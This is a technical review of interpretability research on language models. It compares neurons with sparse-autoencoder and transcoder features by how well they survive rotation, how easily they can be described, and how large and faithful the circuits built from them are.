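The first distance allows any rotation or reflection $Q$ before the comparison, so it does not depend on what individual units respond to. The second allows only a permutation $P$, which reorders the units. For networks of different widths, Khosla and Williams let each unit divide its weight among several partners. They found that deep layers of artificial and biological networks preserve the responses of individual units better than chance.

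Their method also avoids a flaw in simpler scores, which pair each unit with its best match in the other network. By these scores, a wide enough network resembles almost any other. Suppose two networks have three units each and nothing in common, and a third network has six units, one copy of each of theirs. The simpler score rates the third network as a perfect match for both.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the work to several brain systems and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The researchers also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and improve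 generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The full version appeared in 2026.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that image networks, like the brain, contain units selective for categories such as faces, places and food. The importance of these things to people therefore can't fully explain why the brain has such units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, propose a more general explanation. Harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so networks trained on the same hard task have less room to differ. If a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, this constraint also applies to individual units.

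But the task may not fix the axes completely. When Brown and colleagues trained a network with only its first two blocks copied from another and frozen, the later neurons of the two networks matched much better. What a neuron responds to therefore seems to depend partly on details of the earlier layers that are settled more or less by chance.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Yamins and Nayebi's theory covers neurons in an MLP but not the coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. A concept in the stream should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and add only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length to each of the $d$ coordinates.

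In real models, though, some coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in a test set of about 131,000 tokens.

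To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector:

$$K = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}.$$

If the vector points in a random direction, its coordinates behave like draws from a normal distribution and $K$ is about 3. A few extreme coordinates raise $K$ sharply. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and one more equals 20, $K$ is about 74. For the real activations, $K$ was far above 3 through most of the model, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

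The first suspected cause of the outliers was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats coordinates slightly differently from one another. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated basis, but the outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme.

The next possible explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding very large and very small numbers loses some of it, so a model might do better to keep them in separate coordinates. However, rotating all the weights of the trained model changed its loss by less than the difference between training runs.

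Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in. In one, every sublayer applied the same fixed rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. In the other, each read or write used its own rotation. Both models performed as well as the original, and neither had outliers in the stream. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the sublayers used. With separate rotations they almost disappeared, which suggests that outliers arise when many layers work in the same coordinates.

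These models also show that a transformer doesn't need special axes in its residual stream. Brown and colleagues could not rotate a layer that has a nonlinearity without losing accuracy, but the residual stream's preference for certain axes seems to be a side effect of training.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that most language models use. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. For example, if the first gradient for two weights is $(1,\ 0.1)$, ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to it, while Adam's first step, in units of the learning rate, is $(1,\ 1)$. If the weights are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.64,\ 0.78)$, but Adam's step is still $(1,\ 1)$. Rotating that step back to the original axes gives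 $(1.41,\ 0)$, so the choice of axes alone has changed the direction in which Adam moves the model.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by process of elimination but did not claim to have proved it. In 2024 two other researchers tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With gradient descent, it stayed at about 3, even though the model trained for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

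This settles the cause of the outliers in that small model and, together with the earlier elimination of other causes, makes Adam the likely cause in larger ones. But an outlier is only a coordinate with large values, and the kurtosis of an activation can't show whether the coordinates carry any particular information.

### Twelve language models under rotation

de Varda and colleagues tested this in November 2026, on 12 language models from six families with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three of the models were versions of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The units in this experiment are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here.

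They compared the coordinates of each model, $X$, with a set of target signals, $Y$. For each target $j$, they chose the single coordinate whose activity was most strongly correlated with it on some of the inputs, counting negative correlations as matches too. They then measured the correlation of the same pair on inputs they had held back:

$$m(j) = \arg\max_i \left|\rho\big(X_i^{\text{train}},\, Y_j^{\text{train}}\big)\right|, \qquad s = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_j \rho\big(\sigma_j X_{m(j)}^{\text{test}},\, Y_j^{\text{test}}\big),$$

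where $d_Y$ is the number of targets and $\sigma_j$ is the sign of the correlation in the training data. They repeated this while gradually rotating $X$, from no rotation ($\alpha = 0$) to a fully random one ($\alpha = 1$), and averaged over ten random rotations. This is a best-partner score of the kind that Khosla and Williams criticise, but the problem largely cancels out here because a model and its rotated version have the same number of coordinates.

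In the first comparison, the targets were the coordinates of another model given the same 627 sentences. Every pair included Pythia-160M, and one pair was two Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds. The average alignment was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores.

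The second comparison used brain scans from two experiments in which people read these sentences. The targets were voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, in regions that process language. Rotation lowered the alignment from 0.065 to 0.054 in the experiment with 384 sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the one with 243. These correlations are low partly because the data are noisy. Even for the most reliable fifth of the voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated on average at only about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

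In the third comparison, the targets were properties of language that people can name. Some were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a phrase like "caterpillars, and other gems" names the right category. Others were sensory and emotional ratings of words, such as how strongly people associate a word with sight or touch, or how pleasant it is.

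| Target | Original axes minus random axes | Models or pairs with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar, 12 kinds of rule | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
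| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The difference, averaged over the models, was also positive for every target at each of the four depths tested. It was statistically significant in 28 of the 32 combinations of target and depth.

### What a small but consistent effect is worth

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance in a target, and one of 0.25 for about 6%. Using the real axes instead of random ones therefore explains about one percentage point more of the variance in another model's coordinates. Random axes do nearly as well partly because each target is matched with the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates. Many directions in the stream probably also share a few strong patterns of variation.

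The consistency is more impressive than the size of the gain, but 12 out of 12 somewhat overstates it because the tests are not independent. All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, and models from one family have much in common. The average may also hide large differences between coordinates that a researcher would want to know about. If 5% of the targets gained 0.4 from the original axes and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be 0.02.

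Outliers could in principle produce such a gap even if the network's own axes were no more meaningful than the rotated ones. Rotation mixes a few huge coordinates into every new axis, so the rotated axes might do worse only because they all track the same outliers. De Varda and colleagues standardised the coordinates, apparently before rotating them, and left out tokens with extremely large activations. These steps should remove most of the problem.

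The original axes are also far from the best ones available. de Varda and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring rotation, and it beat the original axes for every model and target. On the brain data the gap was moderate. With all the language voxels included, random, original and optimised axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other, so the original axes were about a third of the way from random to best. For the linguistic targets, a single rotation fitted to all of them scored between 0.58 and 0.78, far above the original axes.

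That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that a network's own axes are special. The linguistic targets comprise only 14 yes-or-no properties and nine ratings, and the models have at least several hundred coordinates, so a rotation can align one axis with each target and leave the other axes arbitrary. No rotation could do this for the many thousands of concepts that a language model seems to represent. The result is good evidence that grammaticality doesn't have its own coordinate, though few people would have expected it to have one.

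Important directions in the residual stream need not be axes. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models and found that much of the stream's structure is organised around the direction representing the token the model is about to predict. That direction changes with the prediction, so no fixed axis can represent it.

de Varda and colleagues also fitted linear predictors of the linguistic targets that could use every coordinate. The weights of these predictors were concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones, in all 12 models. They suggest that a sparse code of this kind could reduce interference between concepts, although they did not test this. The predictors are the researchers' own, however. It remains possible that the model's later layers read the same information in some other way.

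Training produces most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, the average advantage of the original axes over random ones was 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. In the four larger sizes, the overall match between the two models peaked early and then fell while the advantage of the original axes kept growing, so a falling match doesn't mean that the axes are becoming arbitrary. The same pattern could explain why Brown and colleagues found a worse match between trained networks than between untrained ones.

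Adam may also contribute to this growth. It scales the updates to the weights that carry each neuron's output into each coordinate of the stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do, and if those neurons recur across models, the coordinate will too. de Varda and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for future work. If it is right, the weak preference in the stream comes from a stronger one in the MLPs.

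De Varda and colleagues note that the axes of the vision networks and sensory cortex studied by Khosla and colleagues come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. They suggest that language may need to reuse the same units for grammar, word meaning and reasoning, which would favour a more mixed code. But the difference may come from the type of layer rather than from language, because convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinearity to each unit and the residual stream has none. A rotation test on the MLP neurons of the same 12 models could separate the two explanations.

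The evidence for special axes is stronger for neurons than for the residual stream, although the most careful test in language models examined the stream. Arora and colleagues' results support this, since their circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP output. Researchers who analyse neurons are therefore not analysing arbitrary directions.

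Recurrence alone doesn't favour neurons over dictionary features, though, since features matched better than neurons between the two small models Bricken and colleagues compared. Part of that advantage may come from the problem Khosla and Williams describe, because each feature's best match was chosen from thousands of candidates and each neuron's from only 512.

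## Which unit is easier to interpret?

Neurons can recur across networks and still be hard to describe. To compare neurons with dictionary features, researchers need to score how easy each unit is to understand. Studies that computed this score differently have reached opposite conclusions.

### From a description to a score

Most scores build on the method of Bills and colleagues, in which one language model describes a unit and a second, the judge, predicts the unit's activity from that description. In the original version, called simulation, the judge predicts the activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

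Simulation is expensive, and for a sparse unit most of the information lies in whether it is on or off. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues therefore gave the judge yes-or-no tasks in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the judge decides whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the unit is active on marked tokens in the passage. Both cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

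The same description can score well on one task and poorly on another. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to linking verbs, as in "this is needed because". The judge scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because it recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because the description left out the contexts in which the verbs matter. Another feature responds to web addresses that contain a query. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, since the judge could recognise an address but couldn't tell which part of it the feature responds to. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores matched the ratings best (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

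The choice of passages can matter as much as the task. One feature responds most strongly to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and more weakly to "buff" and the television character Buffy. A description based only on the strongest examples scored 0.74 on detection, and one based on the whole range scored 0.93. A feature about food showed the opposite pattern. The description based on its strongest examples scored 0.89, while the one based on a sample from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

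The inactive passages usually come from random text, which makes the task too easy. For example, if a feature responds to "bank" only in the financial sense, a judge who thinks it responds to every "bank" will rarely make a mistake, because few random passages contain the word.

Random text also rarely contains passages on which a unit should activate but doesn't. To find such failures, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages similar to each feature's examples. They tested about 2,000 features from a dictionary of a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared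 with 83% for other real examples, so poor passages do not explain the failures. Such failures were uncommon, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or needed a longer context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries became wider. Tian and colleagues did not test neurons.

A description of the text that activates a unit may miss what the unit does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature late in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The contexts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects on the output. A low score can mean that the researcher described the unit's input when its output would have been easier to describe.

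### Neurons on a benchmark built for dictionaries

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with one another on description scoring and seven other measures. Ye and colleagues ran neurons through the same benchmark. The table gives their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 neurons. The SAE and transcoder each have 16,384 features. They tested the neurons once with all activations and once with only the ten largest activations on each token. They also tested the neurons of a network with random weights.

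| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Edits that left other facts alone | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
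| Edits that changed the intended fact | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |

The description score is the share of 14 short passages that the judge classifies correctly. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark chooses four passages where the unit is active and ten at random. (Ye and colleagues report two active passages rather than four.) If all ten random passages are inactive, a judge who always answers "inactive" scores 0.71 without reading the description, and a score of 0.78 is only about 0.07 higher.

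The SAE's lead of 0.010 over the top ten neurons amounts to one more correct passage for every seven units tested. Its lead over all neurons is about one passage per unit, but most of that gap disappears when the weak activations are removed, even though the neurons themselves haven't changed. This is likely because a passage counts as active if the unit exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in it. A neuron with all its activations probably passes this threshold in many random passages unrelated to its description.

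The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B: 0.817 for the SAE, 0.807 for the top ten neurons, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.656 for the random network. However, the error margins in both models are around 0.25, larger than any of these gaps. Karvonen and colleagues also note that description scores often fail to distinguish different kinds of SAE, so similar scores on this test are only weak evidence that two units are equally clear.

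Neurons were not easier to describe in models that had more of them. Ye and colleagues compared Pythia models with between 2,048 and 20,480 neurons per layer, and the description score for all neurons was 0.727 in the smallest model and 0.693 in the largest. If neurons were hard to describe only because layers have too few of them for the concepts they represent, we might expect wider layers to score higher, although larger models also have more concepts to represent.

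On sparse probing, which uses a few units to detect a known concept, the SAE and the full set of neurons score similarly, but the top ten neurons score below the random network. This also happens in Llama, where the top ten score 0.832 and the random network scores 0.837. Discarding weak activations makes neurons easier to describe but worse at detecting known concepts, so neither version of the neurons does well on both tests. The random network can score high because its activations still depend on which words are in the text, and single words often show whether a review is positive.

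Neurons have a clear advantage on absorption. They score zero, and they were trained without the sparsity penalty that encourages absorption in SAEs. But the random network also scores close to zero, so a low absorption score doesn't mean the units are easy to interpret.

The case for dictionaries is strongest on spurious-correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier to recognise someone's profession from data in which profession and gender go together, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then switch off the 20 units most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns:

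$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concept. If accuracy starts at 60% and the best possible is 90%, the SAE's score of 0.170 means a rise to 65.1%, while the neurons' 0.041 means a rise to 61.2%. In Llama the SAE scored 0.219, all neurons 0.048 and the random network 0.053. Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are unstable, ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units are switched off. Even so, a fourfold gap in one model and a larger one in the other is hard to describe as "nearly as interpretable".

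They trust the editing test more, which tries to change one fact about something without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. All the methods left other facts almost unchanged, but this means little because about 99% of the edits also failed to change the intended fact. Neurons and dictionary features perform similarly on this test mainly because editing either one rarely works.

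The title's claim therefore fits the description scores if weak activations are removed, and sparse probing if they are kept. It doesn't fit spurious-correlation removal, and it understates the case for neurons on absorption.

### Fifty units of each kind

One of the paper's authors also rated 50 units from each method by hand, without knowing which method each came from. For each unit, the rater saw the ten passages that activated it most and judged whether it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, to a broader concept, or to nothing recognisable.

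| Unit | Surface pattern | Broader concept | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The rater could interpret 27 of the transcoder features, compared with 14 to 18 of each other type of unit. With one rater and such small samples, the lead over the top ten neurons could be due to chance, though the lead over SAE features and the full set of neurons is less likely to be. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from surface patterns, and the four methods were almost equal on broader concepts.

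The rater could make no sense of 35 of the 50 SAE features, even though the SAE's average description score was 0.782. This must be partly because the automated test is so easy to pass. The two tests also measure different things, since a judge can do well with a description that a person would find too vague to count as an interpretation.

The rater then tried to guess which method each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the units from the full set of neurons, which the rater recognised from their small and variable activation values. For the other three kinds, the guesses were right 13% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A neuron without its weak activations looks much like a dictionary feature when only the strongest examples of each are shown.

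Both the ratings and the description scores used only text on which a unit's activation was positive, so neither covered the negative activations of gated neurons. Ye and colleagues' code can keep these negative activations because, unlike their formula, it selects the largest activations by absolute value.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Ye and colleagues' benchmark includes a random network as a baseline for neurons, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provided a random baseline for dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In one version they kept the trained word embeddings, and in another they randomised those too. They then trained SAEs on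 the random models' residual streams and scored 100 features from each SAE with the fuzzing task.

In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. In the smallest model, the trained version had better scores, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer.

The judge wasn't simply approving everything, because scores fell almost to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the other random models, a word always enters the network as the same vector, and later layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to detect the word. A feature that responds to one rare word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

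The trained and random models did differ in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

A high average score therefore shows that a dictionary's features are easy to describe, but not that the network learned them or uses them. This weakens any argument that a dictionary must have found the network's real parts because its features score well. It also makes the transcoder's lead in the human ratings less impressive, because surface patterns are the kind of feature that a random network can supply. The features of a trained model can still be meaningful, since many of them respond to things that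 no single word reveals.

With all activations included, neurons in the trained Gemma model also have a description score only 0.031 higher than neurons in the random network. Ye and colleagues report no random baseline for neurons with only the ten largest activations included, so it is unclear how much of their higher score in that setting comes from training.

### Strong and weak activations

A sort evaluation doesn't require descriptions of the units. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two, then asked which unit the last passage activates. Guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each setting, using sign-split neurons and transcoder features from one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

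They chose the twenty example passages in two ways. The first took the passages on which each unit was most active. The second ranked each unit's passages by activation, split them into ten equal groups and took one at random from each. With the strongest examples, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores, and the drop was larger when more neurons counted as active on each token. The model, units and judge were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the choice of passages.

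Much of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from which parts of a unit's activation range they sampled. Paulo and colleagues tested each unit on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and on 100 that did not. SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The 2023 Anthropic ratings, which covered weak activations thoroughly, were also higher for features. Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gap, but their descriptions came from ten of a unit's strongest passages and five more sampled in proportion to activation, and their human rater saw only the top ten. Each result seems valid for the part of the range that the study sampled.

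A high sort score doesn't prove that a unit has a single meaning. If a neuron responds to Korean text and to HTTP requests, its ten examples will probably include both, and a judge can easily match another Korean passage to them. The test becomes harder only when a unit responds to more things than ten examples can cover, or to text with no visible pattern.

To find out which of these happens, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 neurons from the same layer and up to 4,096 strong activations of each. They used a standard clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's activations into 16 groups, based on which other neurons were active at the same time. A judge that saw examples from two of a neuron's groups assigned a new passage to the right group 93% of the time. A neuron's broader activity therefore seems to be a response to several recognisable kinds of text, with less noise than the drop in sort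 scores might suggest. These kinds could still be related, as Cammarata's account of neurons predicts, because the judge only had to tell them apart.

The activations a label needs to describe depend on how it will be used. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons affect later layers mostly at the extremes of their activation range, so someone who traces only strong activations can rely on neuron labels about as much as on feature labels. But someone who wants an alarm whenever a unit is active needs a label that also holds for weak activations. Dictionary features are better for this, although Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features also became less accurate at weaker activations.

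### Starting from a known concept

Describing a unit means finding a concept that fits it, while sparse probing means finding a unit that fits a given concept, so a unit can do well in probing and badly in description without either test being wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on every text about tigers and every text about cars. A probe can use it to separate tigers from landscapes perfectly, but "tigers" is only half of a correct description. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this mismatch precise by treating both concepts and units as sets of inputs. Their analysis concerns SAEs, but the same mismatch can arise with neurons.

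This may be why neurons do so well in Shabalin and Piotrowski's probing results. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025, on topics including sentiment, factual recall, programming languages and toxicity. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a classifier to that unit alone. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

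Neurons scored higher than the learned dictionary in all nine comparisons. The gap was smallest on Gemma 3 4B, where neurons scored 0.877 and the transcoder 0.849, and largest on Gemma 2 2B, where the scores were 0.872 and 0.802. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks and worse on 18, and the rest were too close to call. Using 16 units per task instead of one reduced the gap on that model to 0.012.

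Ye and colleagues had found the opposite order on Gemma 2 2B, but the two studies used different tasks and transcoders. Ye and colleagues report results for one layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its score on the test data, which inflates both methods' scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe the neurons as top-k in one place and dense in another, which matters because Ye and colleagues' top ten neurons did much worse at probing than the full set.

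A successful probe doesn't show that a neuron represents the concept being probed for. A probe for a two-word phrase can succeed on a neuron even when the phrase is missing from the examples that activate that neuron most strongly.

Supervised methods are harder to beat than either unit. Someone with labelled examples can fit a logistic regression to a layer's activations without choosing individual units. On the same 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than such baselines. On AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, SAE features did worse at steering than simple methods that work directly with the activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several tasks in their own benchmark.

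Neurons haven't clearly done better than dictionary features against supervised methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders but not with a regression on the whole layer. The most encouraging result for neurons is in steering, where Shafran and colleagues' learned groups of neurons often matched or beat difference-in-means. Supervised methods work only for concepts that a researcher has already thought of, so they can't replace either unit for discovering what else a model represents.

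## Which unit gives smaller and more faithful circuits?

To explain a behaviour, such as how a model chooses between "is" and "are", a researcher has to find the units that together produce it and show that those units are enough to do so. Many researchers, including Dunefsky and colleagues, expected circuits traced through neurons to become too large to handle. Later experiments suggest that whether they do depends heavily on which of the model's internal values count as neurons and how researchers select neurons for the circuit.

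### Measuring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They usually do this by mean ablation, which holds each outside unit at its average activation over similar sentences. If a neuron has an activation of 6 after plural subjects and 2 after equally common singular ones, mean ablation holds it at 4. The neuron then carries no information about the subject, but its value stays within its usual range.

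Let $m$ be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. With $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, $M\setminus C$ for everything else and $\varnothing$ for a model with every unit ablated, the two standard measures are

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

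Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4.0 points above the wrong one, and ablating every unit cuts this lead to 0.5. If the circuit alone produces a lead of 3.3, its faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. If everything except the circuit produces a lead of 0.85, completeness is $0.35/3.5 = 0.1$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness scores are better.

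Completeness is used to detect redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each pick the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But the model also picks the right verb without that circuit, so completeness is 1 as well, which shows that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

### The original gap

Marks and colleagues applied both measures to subject-verb agreement, using four sentence forms. The simplest is "The parents", and one of the harder ones is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. Each sentence has a counterpart that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

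A unit affects the choice of verb if the model's preference changes when the unit is given its value from the partner sentence. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every unit, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and kept the units whose estimated effects were above a threshold. They treated each unit at each token position as a separate node.

In Pythia-70M, 100 SAE nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 of what the paper calls neurons to explain half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 500 SAE nodes and about 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the ability, whereas destroying it by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

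Two details of the comparison favoured SAEs, so these gaps are less decisive than they look. First, a footnote defines a neuron as any coordinate axis of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The SAEs were trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the "neurons" they were compared with were coordinates of those same vectors, not neurons in the strict sense.

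Second, the feature circuits could include error nodes. Marks and colleagues treat the whole difference between an activation and its reconstruction as one node. In Pythia-70M, that node is a 512-dimensional vector, so it can carry far more information than a single coordinate, and they acknowledge that the two can't be compared fairly. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits' performance, although removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

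The circuits that people could read were also much less faithful. For sentences like the one about the athlete, the annotated circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour, though they make sense as an account of how the models detect the subject's number and carry it past the intervening clause.

Feature circuits did help with editing a model. In a 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged from examples that 55 were irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. Accuracy on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They abandoned the same procedure for neurons because almost none were interpretable.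 Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%. These "neurons" were again coordinates rather than real neurons, but Ye and colleagues' weak results on a similar test suggest that real neurons might also have performed poorly.

### Using the hidden activations

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B and included the hidden activations of its MLPs. For each sentence form, they found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. They compared neurons with the coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, and with the features of public SAEs for those three vectors. The SAE circuits could again include error nodes.

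Neuron circuits were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP output because each neuron's contribution is spread over many coordinates. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its activation times a writing vector with 4,096 entries. If all the entries matter equally, a circuit made of coordinates needs 2,048 of them to pass on half of what one neuron contributes.

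The scores used to select units were also more spread out for neurons than for coordinates of the MLP output, with more extreme values. Since the method adds the highest-scoring units first, a few very high scores make a small circuit possible. The highest-scoring coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons came from throughout the model.

Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results. In the 2B model, increasing the number of SAE features from about 16,000 to 65,000 barely changed the size of the feature circuits, so the narrowness of the SAEs probably doesn't explain why neurons came so close to features.

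Using the hidden activations closed much of the size gap between neuron and SAE circuits in Llama, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. The remaining difference depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the units.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

The simplest estimate of a unit's effect on $m$ multiplies $\Delta v$, the change in its activation $v$ between the original sentence and its partner, by the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with $v$. This estimate fails when $m$ levels off. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with $v$ until $v$ reaches 1, then stays flat. If $v$ is 2 in the original sentence and 0 in its partner, the true effect is 1. But the gradient at $v=2$ is zero, so the estimate is zero.

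Integrated gradients, or IG, averages the gradient at $n$ points between the partner's value $v'$ and the original value:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\,v'+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v}.$$

In the example, about half the points lie on the slope, so the average gradient is about 0.5 and the estimate is about $2\times0.5 = 1$. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which requires ten backward passes (the computations that produce gradients). The estimates can still be noisy in a deep model.

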